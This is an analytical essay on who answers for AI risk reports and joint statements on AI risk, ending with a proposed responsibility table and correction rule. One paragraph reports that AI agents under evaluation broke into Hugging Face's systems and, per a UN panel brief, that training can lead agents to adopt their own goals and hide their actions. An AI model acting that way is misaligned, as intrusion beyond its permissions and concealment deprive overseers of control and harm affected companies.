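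After the Council's review, the IPCC (2011) further revised its procedures at a meeting in Kampala in November 2011. Its decisions covered the transparency and quality of reviews and how governments approve summaries.

### The International AI Safety Report

World leaders asked for a shared assessment of advanced AI at a summit at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition of the resulting *International AI Safety Report* in February 2026. Its contributors fall into several layers:

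| Layer | Members | Part in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Yoshua Bengio | Leads the writing team and has "ultimate responsibility" |
| Lead writers | 2 | Lead the writing with the chair and chapter leads |
| Chapter leads | 3 | As above |
| Core writers | 4 | Write |
| Writing group | 24 | Write |
| Senior advisers | 24 | Review a consolidated draft |
| Expert Advisory Panel | Nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations | Advise the chair and give technical feedback |

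Civil society groups and companies also reviewed the draft. The companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, whose products the report assesses.

According to the front matter, the writing team, led by the chair, "jointly had full discretion" over the content, while the chair oversaw the report from beginning to end and has ultimate responsibility for it. The front matter also includes a disclaimer that the report doesn't necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or the governments that supported it.

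Discretion here means that no government or company could dictate the text, much as BMJ's guarantor confirms having controlled the decision to publish. This assurance matters because the report's secretariat is partly inside the UK government's AI Security Institute. But "jointly" doesn't specify who makes the final decision if the chair and a chapter lead disagree, or if two writers do.

The sentence about the chair makes clear that one named person, Bengio, answers for the whole report, as a guarantor would. He is a computer scientist and the report covers subjects from biological weapons to labour markets, so he cannot have checked all of it as a specialist. He is closest to Smith's minister-like guarantor.

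The third statement weakens the other two, because readers can't assume that Bengio, the chair, agrees with the report he answers for. Such a disclaimer is sensible in that the report summarises other people's research, and no one should have to personally believe every sentence of a long document. But the report is advice to policy-makers, which even Dang and Bright hold to a different standard from scientific papers. Because the disclaimer covers every sentence equally, a minister can't tell which findings Bengio would firmly defend and which he merely allowed in.

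The advisory panel's members gave only technical feedback, so a nominee's name doesn't commit the government that chose them. This spares the writers the line-by-line negotiation that an IPCC summary goes through. But no government has agreed to the findings, so a minister who dislikes one can ignore it more easily.

Suppose the minister wants to question the report's finding that several AI companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The table of contents lists a section on biological and chemical risks in the second of three numbered chapters. The list of contributors names three chapter leads and 24 members of the writing group, but it doesn't match the leads to chapters or the writers to sections, though somebody who knew their earlier work could probably guess.

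The minister could instead write to the enquiries address, which belongs to the secretariat at a British government department. The secretariat would presumably pass the question to someone suitable, but it has no stated duty to do so, and the front matter doesn't describe what happens if the report turns out to be wrong.

No author's name appears above the executive summary either, although Bengio and two government ministers each signed a foreword. The summary combines findings from different specialties. A mistake in combining them could easily arise there, and by default the chair answers for it.

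The report had many reviewers, but its description of the review process doesn't include anyone like a review editor. The writers consider the feedback and use it "where appropriate". In the glacier case, the reviewers did their job, but the authors failed to act on their comments. A panel that lets its writers alone decide which feedback to use has less protection against this failure than the IPCC had in 2007.

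The 2025 edition also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. The 2026 edition leaves these out to focus on newer risks, so the chair has fewer specialties to answer for. A new edition is also a chance to correct mistakes, but someone who relied on the old one may not be able to tell whether a claim was dropped because it was wrong, because the evidence changed or because the subject is no longer in scope.

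### The United Nations panel

In August 2025, the UN created its own scientific panel on AI, with 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) require candidates to disclose conflicts of interest and commit to substantial work on the panel, including drafting and reviewing, which should discourage honorary membership. The terms don't mention who signs a report, who answers for its parts or who corrects it.

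The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released a preliminary report in July, after first meeting in March and electing Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. The panel as a body is the report's author and is "responsible for the content and publication of the report". The UN takes no responsibility for the content. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the secretariat doesn't direct the scientific work, and the findings don't need UN approval.

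A list at the front of the report gives each member's name and country, but not their specialty or what they wrote, and nobody signs individually. The report sorts its findings into seven domains, and the table of contents lists no authors for any of them. On biological weapons, for instance, the panel concludes that AI is lowering the level of expertise needed, but that the extent of the risk is poorly understood. A virologist who thought this too cautious, or not cautious enough, would not know which of the 40 people listed had written it, and could try the two co-chairs first.

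The report also names three people from the United Nations University who provided "editing and drafting support" and answered to the panel on matters of substance. Naming them is better than what drug companies did with their medical writers, though a reader can't tell how much of the text these three drafted.

According to the disclaimer, the report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement with the findings". "Unilateral" makes little sense here and is probably a slip for "unanimous" or "unqualified". The unclear wording is unfortunate because this sentence defines what the 40 members agreed to.

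Even so, this commits the members to more than the International AI Safety Report asks of its writers, because they say that they broadly agree. But a member challenged on a particular finding can reply that it was one of the points they didn't endorse, and all 40 could say this about the same finding. The disclaimer doesn't specify how many members would have to object before the panel removed a sentence. The panel's mandate includes documenting scientific disagreement, so dissenters may be able to get their views into the text, but unlike IPCC authors, they have no explicit right to do so.

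This became more important in September 2026, when the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, a brief about an incident that summer. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel concluded that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal their actions. That conclusion depends on several kinds of expertise. A security specialist can judge how the agents got in, but a different expert has to judge whether their behaviour reveals a goal, and somebody has to connect the incident with the wider research on misaligned agents.

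The panel issued the brief in its own name, as an "advance unedited version". The press release quotes two members, Bengio and the software engineer Qinghua Lu, and offers interviews with selected members during that week's meetings in New York. Someone who found a flaw in the argument a month later would have had to contact the press office first.

Ministers may also mistake the panel and the International AI Safety Report for independent sources. Bengio leads one and co-leads the other, and panel members Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf were senior advisers to the Safety Report. The panel's report also cites the Safety Report, including for its central point that policymakers must often decide before the evidence is in. Some overlap is unavoidable in a small field, and there is nothing improper in it. But a mistake in the Safety Report could reappear in the panel's report, as the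 New Scientist date did in the IPCC's, and the agreement between them would then look like confirmation.

The panel has promised to update its report as the field changes. An update differs from a correction because it lets the panel replace a claim without admitting that the claim was wrong when first made. The IPCC's protocol distinguishes updates from corrections, but the panel's terms of reference do not.

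The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI may not last long enough to answer for its reports. Its members' term ends on 11 February 2029, according to Leila Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington, and the General Assembly may decide in 2027 whether to continue the panel. If the Assembly doesn't continue it, there will be no sitting co-chairs to take up a complaint about the 2026 report. According to the web page for the panel's *Preliminary Report*, the next annual report is expected to inform a UN meeting in May 2027, so the panel has time to adopt a complaints procedure before then.

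### Four questions for each body

A critic who doubts one finding would find it easiest to pursue that doubt with the IPCC. The International AI Safety Report states most clearly who is responsible for the whole report, while the IPCC divides that responsibility between scientists and governments, and the UN panel gives it to all 40 members together. Both AI bodies say much more about who took part than about who wrote what.

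| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report 2026 | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote this part? | The chapter's lead authors, using material from contributing authors | Some of 34 named people, whom the contributor list doesn't match to sections | Some of 40 members, with three drafting staff |
| Who checked it? | Expert reviewers and governments, with review editors overseeing how authors handle their comments | Outside specialists, senior advisers, government nominees, companies and civil society groups, with the writers deciding what to change | The members themselves, with wider consultation planned for later reports |
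| Who answers for the whole? | The co-chairs who draft a volume's summary and the governments that approve it | The chair | The panel as a body |
| Who corrects it? | The current co-chairs, with the original authors, under a published protocol | The front matter names nobody, but gives the secretariat's address for enquiries | The terms of reference name nobody, but the panel promises updates |

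## What does a signature on a joint statement about AI risk commit the signer to?

The members of an expert panel write or review the report that carries their names. People who sign a joint statement on AI risk have usually done none of the research behind it, and many first see the text when it is finished. If the statement were a medical paper, most of them would be honorary authors, but signing doesn't give them unearned credit for research. They lend their standing to the text, and the organisers hope readers will take it more seriously because a Nobel laureate or the head of an AI company has signed.

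### Four statements

The best-known joint statement about AI risk is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence published in May 2023. Its more than 350 initial signers, including leading AI researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, urged the world to treat reducing the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The Center sorts signers into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", which gives readers a rough idea of who knows about AI. But the statement also compares AI with nuclear war. The "Other Notable Figures" include Christine Parthemore, who ran a centre on strategic weapons, and Alan Robock, a climate scientist who has studied nuclear winter. They probably knew more about nuclear war than most of the AI scientists did.

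According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organisers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact. The release's headline went further than the sentence people had signed, putting the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War". A signer might have thought nuclear war much more likely but still wanted AI risk to have the same priority because so few people were working on it.

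In October 2025, signers of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing AI that far outperforms all humans at nearly every mental task. The ban would last at least until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. At one point the organisers' page showed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 collected by the campaign group Ekō. The organisers describe the dangers in a separate paragraph headed "Context", so signing doesn't clearly endorse that description. Here too, the publicity attributed to the statement something the signed text doesn't mention. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* says the statement "underscores" the potential of AI tools for a "pro-human AI renaissance".

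In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. The organisers' page listed 1,171 signers, and the programmer Simon Willison later gave the number as 1,324. akrolsmir's copy of the list from 28 July (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) has 1,134 signers, of whom 267 are anonymous. Employees may have good reasons to hide their names, but a critic can't ask an anonymous signer to explain anything.

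*The MisAnthropic Statement* appeared on 18 November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's planned stock-market listing. In three sentences, its signers accuse Anthropic of racing to build an AI that the company warns could be dangerous, and conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". About 430 people had signed by the following evening (Frank 2026, *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*), and the Center for AI Safety counted over 1,000 by 24 November.

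### Signing without agreeing

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signers why they had signed. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions.

Almost none of the 37 signers had much hope of a six-month pause, and most didn't expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter warned of. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who directs research at an AI institute, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signer hadn't read the whole letter. Benjamin Rosman, who runs a robotics laboratory in South Africa, said, "Obviously you don't agree with everything when you sign a document like this." He had weighed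 up the letter and found that it matched his views on average.

The sample is small, and people with unusual reasons may have been more eager to reply. But even a few such signers show that signing a letter doesn't mean agreeing with every line. Habgood-Coote holds authors to a norm of sincerity, under which they should believe what they claim and not intend to mislead. If signing a letter meant asserting everything in it, Vardi would have broken this norm. It seems fairer to say he was asserting something simpler. All the signers whom Struckman and Kupiec heard from thought AI companies were moving too fast, and they wanted developers, regulators or the public to pay attention. Readers of the letter couldn't have known that some signers meant only this.

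Signers of *Pacing the Frontier* could add comments alongside the statement, and akrolsmir copied 70 of them. Danny Sawyer of Google believes a careless attempt to pace AI could do more harm than good, but he signed because a plan researched in advance would be better than a sudden reaction to a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know whether automated AI research was the right thing to pace, and Lauren Deason of Meta wanted much more clarity about what pacing meant. At Anthropic, Jeremy Hadfield didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet, while Elizabeth Edwards-Appell called building AI smarter than humans without knowing how to control it "an insane and suicidal thing to do".

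People with different views of the risks could all sign the statement because it asks only for preparation. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes that the statement separates laying the groundwork for intervention from intervening now, and doesn't spell out the full dangers.

A few signers also explain in a comment what their view is based on. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the team that trains the base models behind Anthropic's Claude, reports that the models do more of this work every month. Dawn Song of Meta cites tests in which AI agents found and exploited real software flaws. A critic could ask either of them for details. But only about 6% of the signers on the July list left a comment.

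The superintelligence statement similarly lets signers add up to 600 characters beside their names, according to *Regardless of X, you can still just sign*, a post urging more people to sign. Mowshowitz, who signed, gave a longer explanation in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence*. He reads the text as opposing any action with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence under present conditions. His reading is clearer than the statement itself, but it doesn't bind the other signers.

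### One statement, seven claims

The three sentences about Anthropic contain at least seven claims. The table matches them with signers whose jobs or published work suggest relevant knowledge.

| Claim | Kind of claim | Signers with relevant knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improving AI could concentrate power and escape human control | Predictive | Thomas Dietterich and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, AI researchers |
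| Anthropic is racing to build it first | Technical and factual | Igor Babuschkin, co-founder of xAI; Gretchen Krueger, formerly of OpenAI |
| It uses safety branding to court investors, employees and the public | Factual, with a judgement of motive | Oliver Hart, an economist who studies firms and contracts |
| It has quietly weakened its safety pledges | Factual | Tyler Johnston, whose Midas Project monitors AI companies |
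| It has lobbied for self-serving regulation | Factual, with a judgement of motive | Jason Van Beek, who runs government affairs at the Future of Life Institute |
| It is not a safe AI company | Evaluative | Stephen Casper and Geoffrey Irving, AI safety researchers |
| People must reject its attempt to amass power | Moral and political | Jeff McMahan, a moral philosopher; Lawrence Lessig, a law professor |

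The signers include three winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They may also have compared two versions of a company's safety policy, but the medal isn't evidence of that, and the signing form has no space to say so. The form requires a name and an email address, and has optional fields for a title and an affiliation.

The signers don't have to accept the prediction, because strictly speaking they affirm only that Anthropic has made it. Someone who finds the prediction exaggerated can still accuse the company of acting against its own words. This may explain the odd mixture of signers Constantin (2026) describes in *‘Not a safe AI company’*. They include Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who belongs to a movement that wants AI to advance faster, and leaders of PauseAI, which wants development to stop.

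The claim about safety pledges is the easiest to check. The organisers point to Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause, as Constantin reports. Anyone can read the old and new policies without technical training. Whether the company weakened its pledges "quietly" depends on how it announced the change.

The claim that Anthropic isn't a safe AI company draws on most of the other claims, and it also depends on a standard of safety. One signer might think Anthropic is less safe than its rivals, while another might think no company can be safe if it is building self-improving AI. Both could sign without noticing that they mean different things by it, and readers can't tell which view they are agreeing with.

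The people who know most about a claim may also have an interest in it. Babuschkin now runs another AI company, and Van Beek's job is to influence AI policy. This doesn't make them wrong, but a medical journal would have asked them to fill in a disclosure form. Readers of the statement have to infer these interests from the signers' affiliations.

### A position paper with 72 authors

A long list of authors sometimes serves much the same purpose as a list of signers. Scientists in many fields call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. In 2017, 72 researchers proposed lowering this threshold to 0.5% for claims of new discoveries. Their paper is only a few pages long and a handful of people could have written it, so the other names were presumably there to show how many respected researchers supported the change.

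But the 72 were authors, and they published an argument. They calculated how weak the evidence from a result just under the old threshold can be and replied to likely objections. They also acknowledged that they disagreed about the best way to improve research and that many of them preferred other statistical methods. A reader who found a mistake in the calculations could expect any of them to take it seriously, but couldn't expect that of someone who had only signed a one-sentence statement.

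A group of 88 soon responded with its own paper, which argued that researchers should choose a threshold for each study and justify it. Counting authors couldn't settle which proposal was better, so statisticians had to compare the arguments both papers gave.

### What a joint statement could borrow

A joint statement could at least name its drafter, who is the best person to ask about its wording. *The MisAnthropic Statement* names no drafter, so readers don't know whom to ask about the word "quietly". In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety describes itself as having "joined" a coalition in signing the statement, although the statement's contact addresses are the Center's own.

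A commenter on *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence* describes how scientific bodies revise their position statements until no signer has a major objection. Readers may want to know who took part in the drafting. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording of *Pacing the Frontier*. About 330 of the signers on the July list were OpenAI employees. Employees may be more comfortable signing a text that their company helped draft, which affects how independent their signatures are.

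A statement also needs a spokesperson to respond when somebody disputes a claim. Suppose Anthropic showed that it had prominently announced the change to its pledges. The drafter could delete "quietly", but over a thousand people had agreed to the original wording, so the spokesperson would have to tell them about the correction and let them withdraw. The 2023 and 2025 statements would rarely need such corrections, because a call for a priority or a ban contains little that a new fact could refute.

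The most useful addition would be a short note from each signer about which claims they endorse and on what basis. Johnston might write that he had compared the policies himself. A Fields medallist might endorse the overall judgement based on other people's research and take no position on the lobbying. Readers could then count the signers who had examined the evidence for a particular claim, a number that would be much smaller than a thousand but more informative.

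### The case for asking little

Organisers have a good reason not to ask for such notes. Dan Hendrycks, the Center for AI Safety's director, told Fortune that the 2023 statement was kept to one sentence because the main message can get lost in a longer text and "people might object to small details" (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*). Altman had criticised the pause letter for lacking technical nuance about where to pause, but he signed the single sentence, which doesn't mention a pause. If every signer had to specify claims and evidence, many busy people wouldn't bother, and opponents could quote the reservations of those who did.

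Meyer saw a drawback in the statement's lack of detail. It probably appealed to company leaders because the statement didn't call for any concrete action that might limit their options. Readers have little reason to expect anything later from people who sign a statement like this.

Still, asking little of signers suits the purpose organisers often state, which is to create common knowledge. People who privately worry about AI may stay silent because each thinks the others aren't worried. A public list shows them all that others share their worry, and that the others know this too. Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, thought coordination would become possible once people in China, the United States and the companies knew that the rest also wanted to slow down.

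On this view, signers testify to their own concern and don't vouch for the truth of every claim, so they need no special expertise. The environmentalist Bill McKibben didn't have to understand neural networks to tell Fortune that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it might address this danger in time. Likewise, tens of thousands of public signatures are some evidence of the "strong public buy-in" that the superintelligence statement makes a condition for lifting the ban, or at least of its absence so far. They are not evidence about whether scientists agree that superintelligence would be safe.

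This defence works well for a sentence about priorities but less well for an accusation, because a thousand people's concern doesn't make it more likely that a company lobbied for self-serving rules. Organisers also weaken the defence when they advertise the signers' expertise. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety drew attention to signers who had won the Turing Award, three in all, and to others who had written standard AI textbooks, which encourages readers to treat the signatures as evidence that the risk is real.

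Optional notes would avoid most of the drawbacks. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI described his comment on *Pacing the Frontier* as "a bit of a conflicted endorsement", and the organisers printed it. More than a thousand of his colleagues and competitors signed the same short text, most without commenting.

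## What would a statement of responsibility for an AI risk report look like?

The members of an expert panel divide the work, so they can tell readers much more than the signers of a joint statement can. They can state who answers for each part of a conclusion, who checked it and what will happen if it is wrong. Several AI papers already do some of this.

### Earlier attempts

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) lists authors under section headings. A reader who doubts the section on language can see that Isabel Papadimitriou and Christopher Manning wrote it, which the byline of more than 100 people doesn't show. But the introduction, which summarises the sections and draws them together, lists no authors, so a reader who objects to the synthesis would probably have to start with the corresponding author, Percy Liang.

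Other AI papers limit what their authors endorse. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) has a footnote saying that authorship doesn't imply endorsement of every aspect of the report, except for the five corresponding authors. Those five are a little like guarantors, though the footnote doesn't commit them to doing anything about a mistake. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) has a similar disclaimer for its 24 authors but makes no exception for the two corresponding authors, so readers can't be sure that anybody endorses the whole paper.

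*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) goes further by breaking a composite conclusion into parts and describing how experts checked them. It models nine kinds of cyberattack. One expert reviewed each baseline model, which describes the risk without AI. Nine experts then estimated how much AI would add to one of the risks, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the other eight, AI models simulating experts made the estimates, and one human expert looked through them for implausible values. Readers can see how much checking each number received, but the summary doesn't name the reviewers.

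An outside reviewer can also publish its findings, which give readers much more information than a label such as "externally reviewed". METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reviewed one section of Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. In that section, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion, partly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, but thought the evidence in the report was not enough to establish it. METR also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. It disclosed that it had seen non-public material and promised a further review if Anthropic's revisions affected its opinion.

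Scientists have proposed more detailed records. A working group's report to the International Union of Pure and Applied Physics (IUPAP) suggested that large collaborations publish a web page for each paper, showing in detail who contributed to the analysis, calibration and other essential work. IUPAP (2008) left this optional. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) recommends "accountability mapping", which means naming the human responsible for verifying each contribution by an AI system. In Clement's authorship matrix, the guarantor also deals with queries after publication. Journal editors pass the queries on and receive a report of the outcome.

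### Canada's mining rule

The most complete working model for a statement of responsibility comes from mining. A report on a proposed mine often combines a geologist's estimate of how much metal is in the ground with an engineer's judgment of whether a plant can extract it. According to OHS Insider's *National Instrument 43-101*, Canada introduced the role of "qualified person" for such reports after the Bre-X scandal, in which a company's huge gold discovery in Indonesia turned out to be a fraud.

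The Ontario Securities Commission's *National Instrument 43-101 Standards of Disclosure for Mineral Projects* (2023) requires each qualified person who prepares or supervises part of a report to sign a certificate. The certificate lists the items that person is responsible for, their qualifications, and any earlier involvement with the property, and states whether they are independent of the company. They also certify that, to the best of their knowledge on the report's effective date, their part contains everything needed to keep it from being misleading. They can't disclaim responsibility for that part.

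When the company publishes technical information, it must also state whether a qualified person verified the data, describe how, and explain any failure to verify it. It must keep the underlying records for seven years. CIM, Canada's mining institute, warns that a report doesn't comply with the rule if a certificate doesn't list the items its signer is responsible for.

A signer sometimes has to rely on someone else, for instance on a legal or tax question. According to Mondaq, which publishes articles by lawyers, the report must then identify the source, the extent of the reliance and which parts of the report it affects. The writer of an AI risk report could do the same when using a finding from a virologist or a security researcher.

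The mining rule has limits as a model. It doesn't require any one person to answer for the whole report. Some signers also try to avoid responsibility, even though a regulator backs the rule. Another article on Mondaq reports that authors often add blanket disclaimers that the rule doesn't allow. CIM's *National Instrument 43-101* (2025) describes a proposal to replace the rule because its definitions haven't kept up with the industry.

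None of these examples gives an AI risk report an owner for every part, a separate owner for the synthesis step, a guarantor and a rule for corrections. The new design below combines ideas from all of them, and nobody has tried it.

### Five findings about hospitals

Suppose a panel advising a government concludes that AI agents, systems that can carry out long tasks with little supervision, will raise the number of damaging cyberattacks on hospitals within two years. Before anyone can answer for this conclusion, the panel has to decide what would make it false.

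A "damaging attack" is one that forces a hospital to cancel treatment for at least a day. An attack counts once, however many hospitals it disrupts. The report's effective date is 31 December 2026, so the two years end on 31 December 2028. "Raise" means that attackers will carry out more damaging attacks in the second year than they would have without AI agents. If attacks rose only because of a war, the conclusion would be false. The panel considers the conclusion 80% likely to be true.

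The panel's five findings, with invented figures for one country, are:

- **Model capability:** in tests, AI agents can complete most stages of a break-in to a simulated hospital network.
- **Attackers:** about 50 criminal groups each make about 40 attempts on hospitals a year, and agents would let them make more attempts for the same money.
- **Hospital defences:** many hospitals take weeks to fix known security flaws.
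- **Past incidents:** 40 attempts did damage in the latest year, up from 25 the year before.
- **Forecast:** in the second year, agents will raise the number of attempts by 30% and the share that succeed by a quarter.

A real panel would have trouble finding such figures. Murray and colleagues group healthcare with other targets, including financial services and information technology, so their models don't provide separate figures for hospitals. They also found that attackers publish very little and victims may keep quiet to protect their reputations.

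The synthesis step combines the findings. It can borrow three of the four factors in Murray and colleagues' models, leaving out the cost of the damage:

damaging attacks a year = groups × attempts per group × share of attempts that succeed.

The latest year had 50 × 40 = 2,000 attempts, of which 40, or 2%, did damage. With agents, each group would make 52 attempts and 2.5% would succeed:

50 × 52 × 0.025 = 65.

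If nothing else changed, agents would therefore add 25 damaging attacks a year. A more careful panel would use ranges instead of single numbers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains how to draw many random values from each expert's range and combine them to show how uncertain the total is.

### The statement

The panel's statement of responsibility has a row for each finding and one for the synthesis step. Its warrant column records how far someone other than the producer could confirm the work. "Data seen" means the checker examined the underlying records. "Reasoning checked" means the checker followed the argument or calculation but took the evidence as given. "Judgement only" means the finding rests on an expert opinion that no existing record could confirm.

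| Part | Who produced it | Who checked it, and how | Warrant | Who replies to challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model capability | AI tester | A second testing team reran a fifth of the tests and read the logs of the rest | Data seen | AI tester |
| Attackers | Criminologist | A police analyst read the argument but couldn't share case files | Reasoning checked | Criminologist |
| Hospital defences | Hospital security officer | An auditor examined the records of all 60 hospitals in the survey | Data seen | Hospital security officer |
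| Past incidents | Statistician | A second statistician repeated the calculation from a spreadsheet, without opening the incident reports | Reasoning checked | Statistician |
| Forecast | Forecaster | Two outside forecasters made their own estimates before seeing the panel's | Judgement only | Forecaster |
| Synthesis step | Lead writer | The other five confirmed that the lead writer had used their findings correctly, and an outside economist checked the reasoning | Reasoning checked | Lead writer |

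A published statement would normally give names instead of these job titles. It would also list a deputy for each person who replies, in case that person dies, falls ill or changes jobs.

The outside forecasters work first because reviewers who start from a finished estimate may drift towards it. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their own reviews, where each expert received a completed model to correct.

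The conclusion as a whole also needs a warrant, which can't be higher than the lowest warrant among the parts it depends on. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026) proposes a similar rule for mathematics. Under that rule, a theorem can't receive the top grade for verification if its proof relies on a lemma, or intermediate result, that an AI system produced and nobody checked. The hospital conclusion depends on the forecast, so its warrant is "judgement only", even though the panel has test logs and survey records for some of the other parts. A minister should see this label beside the conclusion in the executive summary.

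Panel members may have used AI systems for their own parts. The statistician, for example, may have used one to sort hundreds of incident reports. Disclosing this isn't enough. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) points out that disclosure doesn't determine who understands the resulting judgements and answers for them. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) says the human contributor should understand what they delegated and remain responsible for any claim it supports. The statistician therefore answers for the sorting as if he had done it by hand.

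### What the chair can sign

The chair of the panel is its guarantor. If the chair promised "I have checked it", the wording might be:

> I have examined the evidence and the reasoning behind every finding in this report, and I vouch that they are sound.

A chair would need the expertise of a security tester, a criminologist and a statistician to sign this truthfully, as well as access to police files that the panel's own checker couldn't share. A chair who is a security researcher could make that promise for the finding on model capability and be listed in that row as an extra checker.

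The "I will answer for it" version is longer because it has to specify what the chair will do:

> I had the power to stop publication. I have read the whole report and think its conclusion follows from its findings. I have seen evidence that the checks in the table took place, but I have not checked the specialists' evidence myself. To the best of my knowledge on 31 December 2026, nothing in the report, or missing from it, makes the conclusion misleading. Until 31 December 2029, I will make sure that every serious challenge receives a reasoned reply, and I will publish any correction that the panel's rules require.

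A chair could truthfully sign this after a few days' work. "Seen evidence" means reading the second testing team's log or the auditor's notes, because an assurance alone can be as empty as the Surgisphere paper's statement about access to data. The sentence about following from the findings commits the chair to more than the International AI Safety Report commits its own chair to, since that report's disclaimer covers the chair's views and everyone else's. Without the last sentence, some readers would assume that an eminent chair had checked everything.

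The promise runs for a year after the forecast ends, which leaves time to count the attacks and settle any dispute about the count. The panel has to keep its records for at least that long, and the seven years in the mining rule would be a sensible minimum.

### A correction rule

The panel adopts a correction rule before it publishes the report:

1. An error is a false statement, a wrong calculation, a misreported source or a faulty inference that the panel could have found with the information available on the effective date. New evidence leads to an update instead. A forecast that doesn't come true isn't in itself an error.
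2. Anyone can report an error. Within 30 days, the person who replies for that row must accept it or explain in writing why there is none.
3. If the critic still disagrees and gives reasons, three outside experts decide by majority within 60 days. The panel chooses them before publication, and neither the producer nor the chair can overrule them. Meanwhile, the panel marks the finding as disputed.
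4. Once somebody has established an error, the lead writer has 14 days to work out what else it affects, including the conclusion.
5. The chair then immediately publishes the correction, with the old wording still visible, and sends it to everyone who received the report.

Even a disputed case would take no more than about three and a half months. Reviews under the IPCC's protocol can take eight months. That may be acceptable for a report that governments use for years, but it is a third of the period a two-year forecast covers.

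### An error in the incident data

On 1 March 2027, a manager at one of the hospitals writes to the panel. Her hospital is in the incident data, but the attack was on a company that supplied software to ten hospitals. Under the panel's definition, the attack should count once.

She can see from the table that the statistician answers challenges about past incidents. The statistician opens the reports and finds that the AI system counted the attack once for each of the ten hospitals. The second statistician couldn't have noticed this, because the spreadsheet contained only the totals. Readers could have seen a hint of the danger in the warrant, since "reasoning checked" meant that no checker had opened the reports.

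Murray and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with counting campaigns and attacks. In a campaign, one group may send thousands of phishing emails, while an attack has a single target. Someone who combines figures from several sources without noticing which are for campaigns and which are for attacks can easily get the wrong total.

The statistician accepts the error on 12 March and lowers the number of damaging attacks from 40 to 31. The share of attempts that succeed falls from 2% to 1.55%. If the forecast stayed the same, the total with agents would fall from 65 to about 50:

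50 × 52 × (0.0155 × 1.25) ≈ 50.

But the lead writer also has to find out who else used the figure. The forecaster had treated the rise from 25 damaging attacks to 40, a 60% increase, as a sign that agents were already helping criminals. The true rise was from 25 to 31, or 24%. The forecaster now expects agents to raise attempts by only 20% and the success rate by 10%, which gives

50 × 48 × (0.0155 × 1.10) ≈ 41.

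Agents would therefore add about 10 damaging attacks a year, not 25. The panel still expects a rise, but now puts the probability at 70% instead of 80%. The chair publishes the correction on 26 March. The findings on capability and defences don't change, because neither used the incident data.

If no one had owned the synthesis step, the panel might have changed 40 to 31 in one chapter without updating the forecast. The second statistician now opens the reports as well, so the panel can raise the warrant for past incidents to "data seen", but the warrant for the conclusion is still "judgement only".

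### Would experts agree to it?

Naming people exposes them to harassment. A criminologist who studies ransomware gangs may not want those gangs to know who advised the government. *Considering Contribution Statements in Visualization and HCI Research* (2026) quotes an older warning that a classification that makes work visible can also make surveillance easier. The panel could publish the criminologist's qualifications and interests but not the name, and pass questions through its office. A critic would still get a reply, but readers would find it harder to judge the expert's record or notice a conflict of interest. The chair and the lead writer have to be named publicly, and the chair should be able to refuse abusive or repeated complaints by publishing a short reason.

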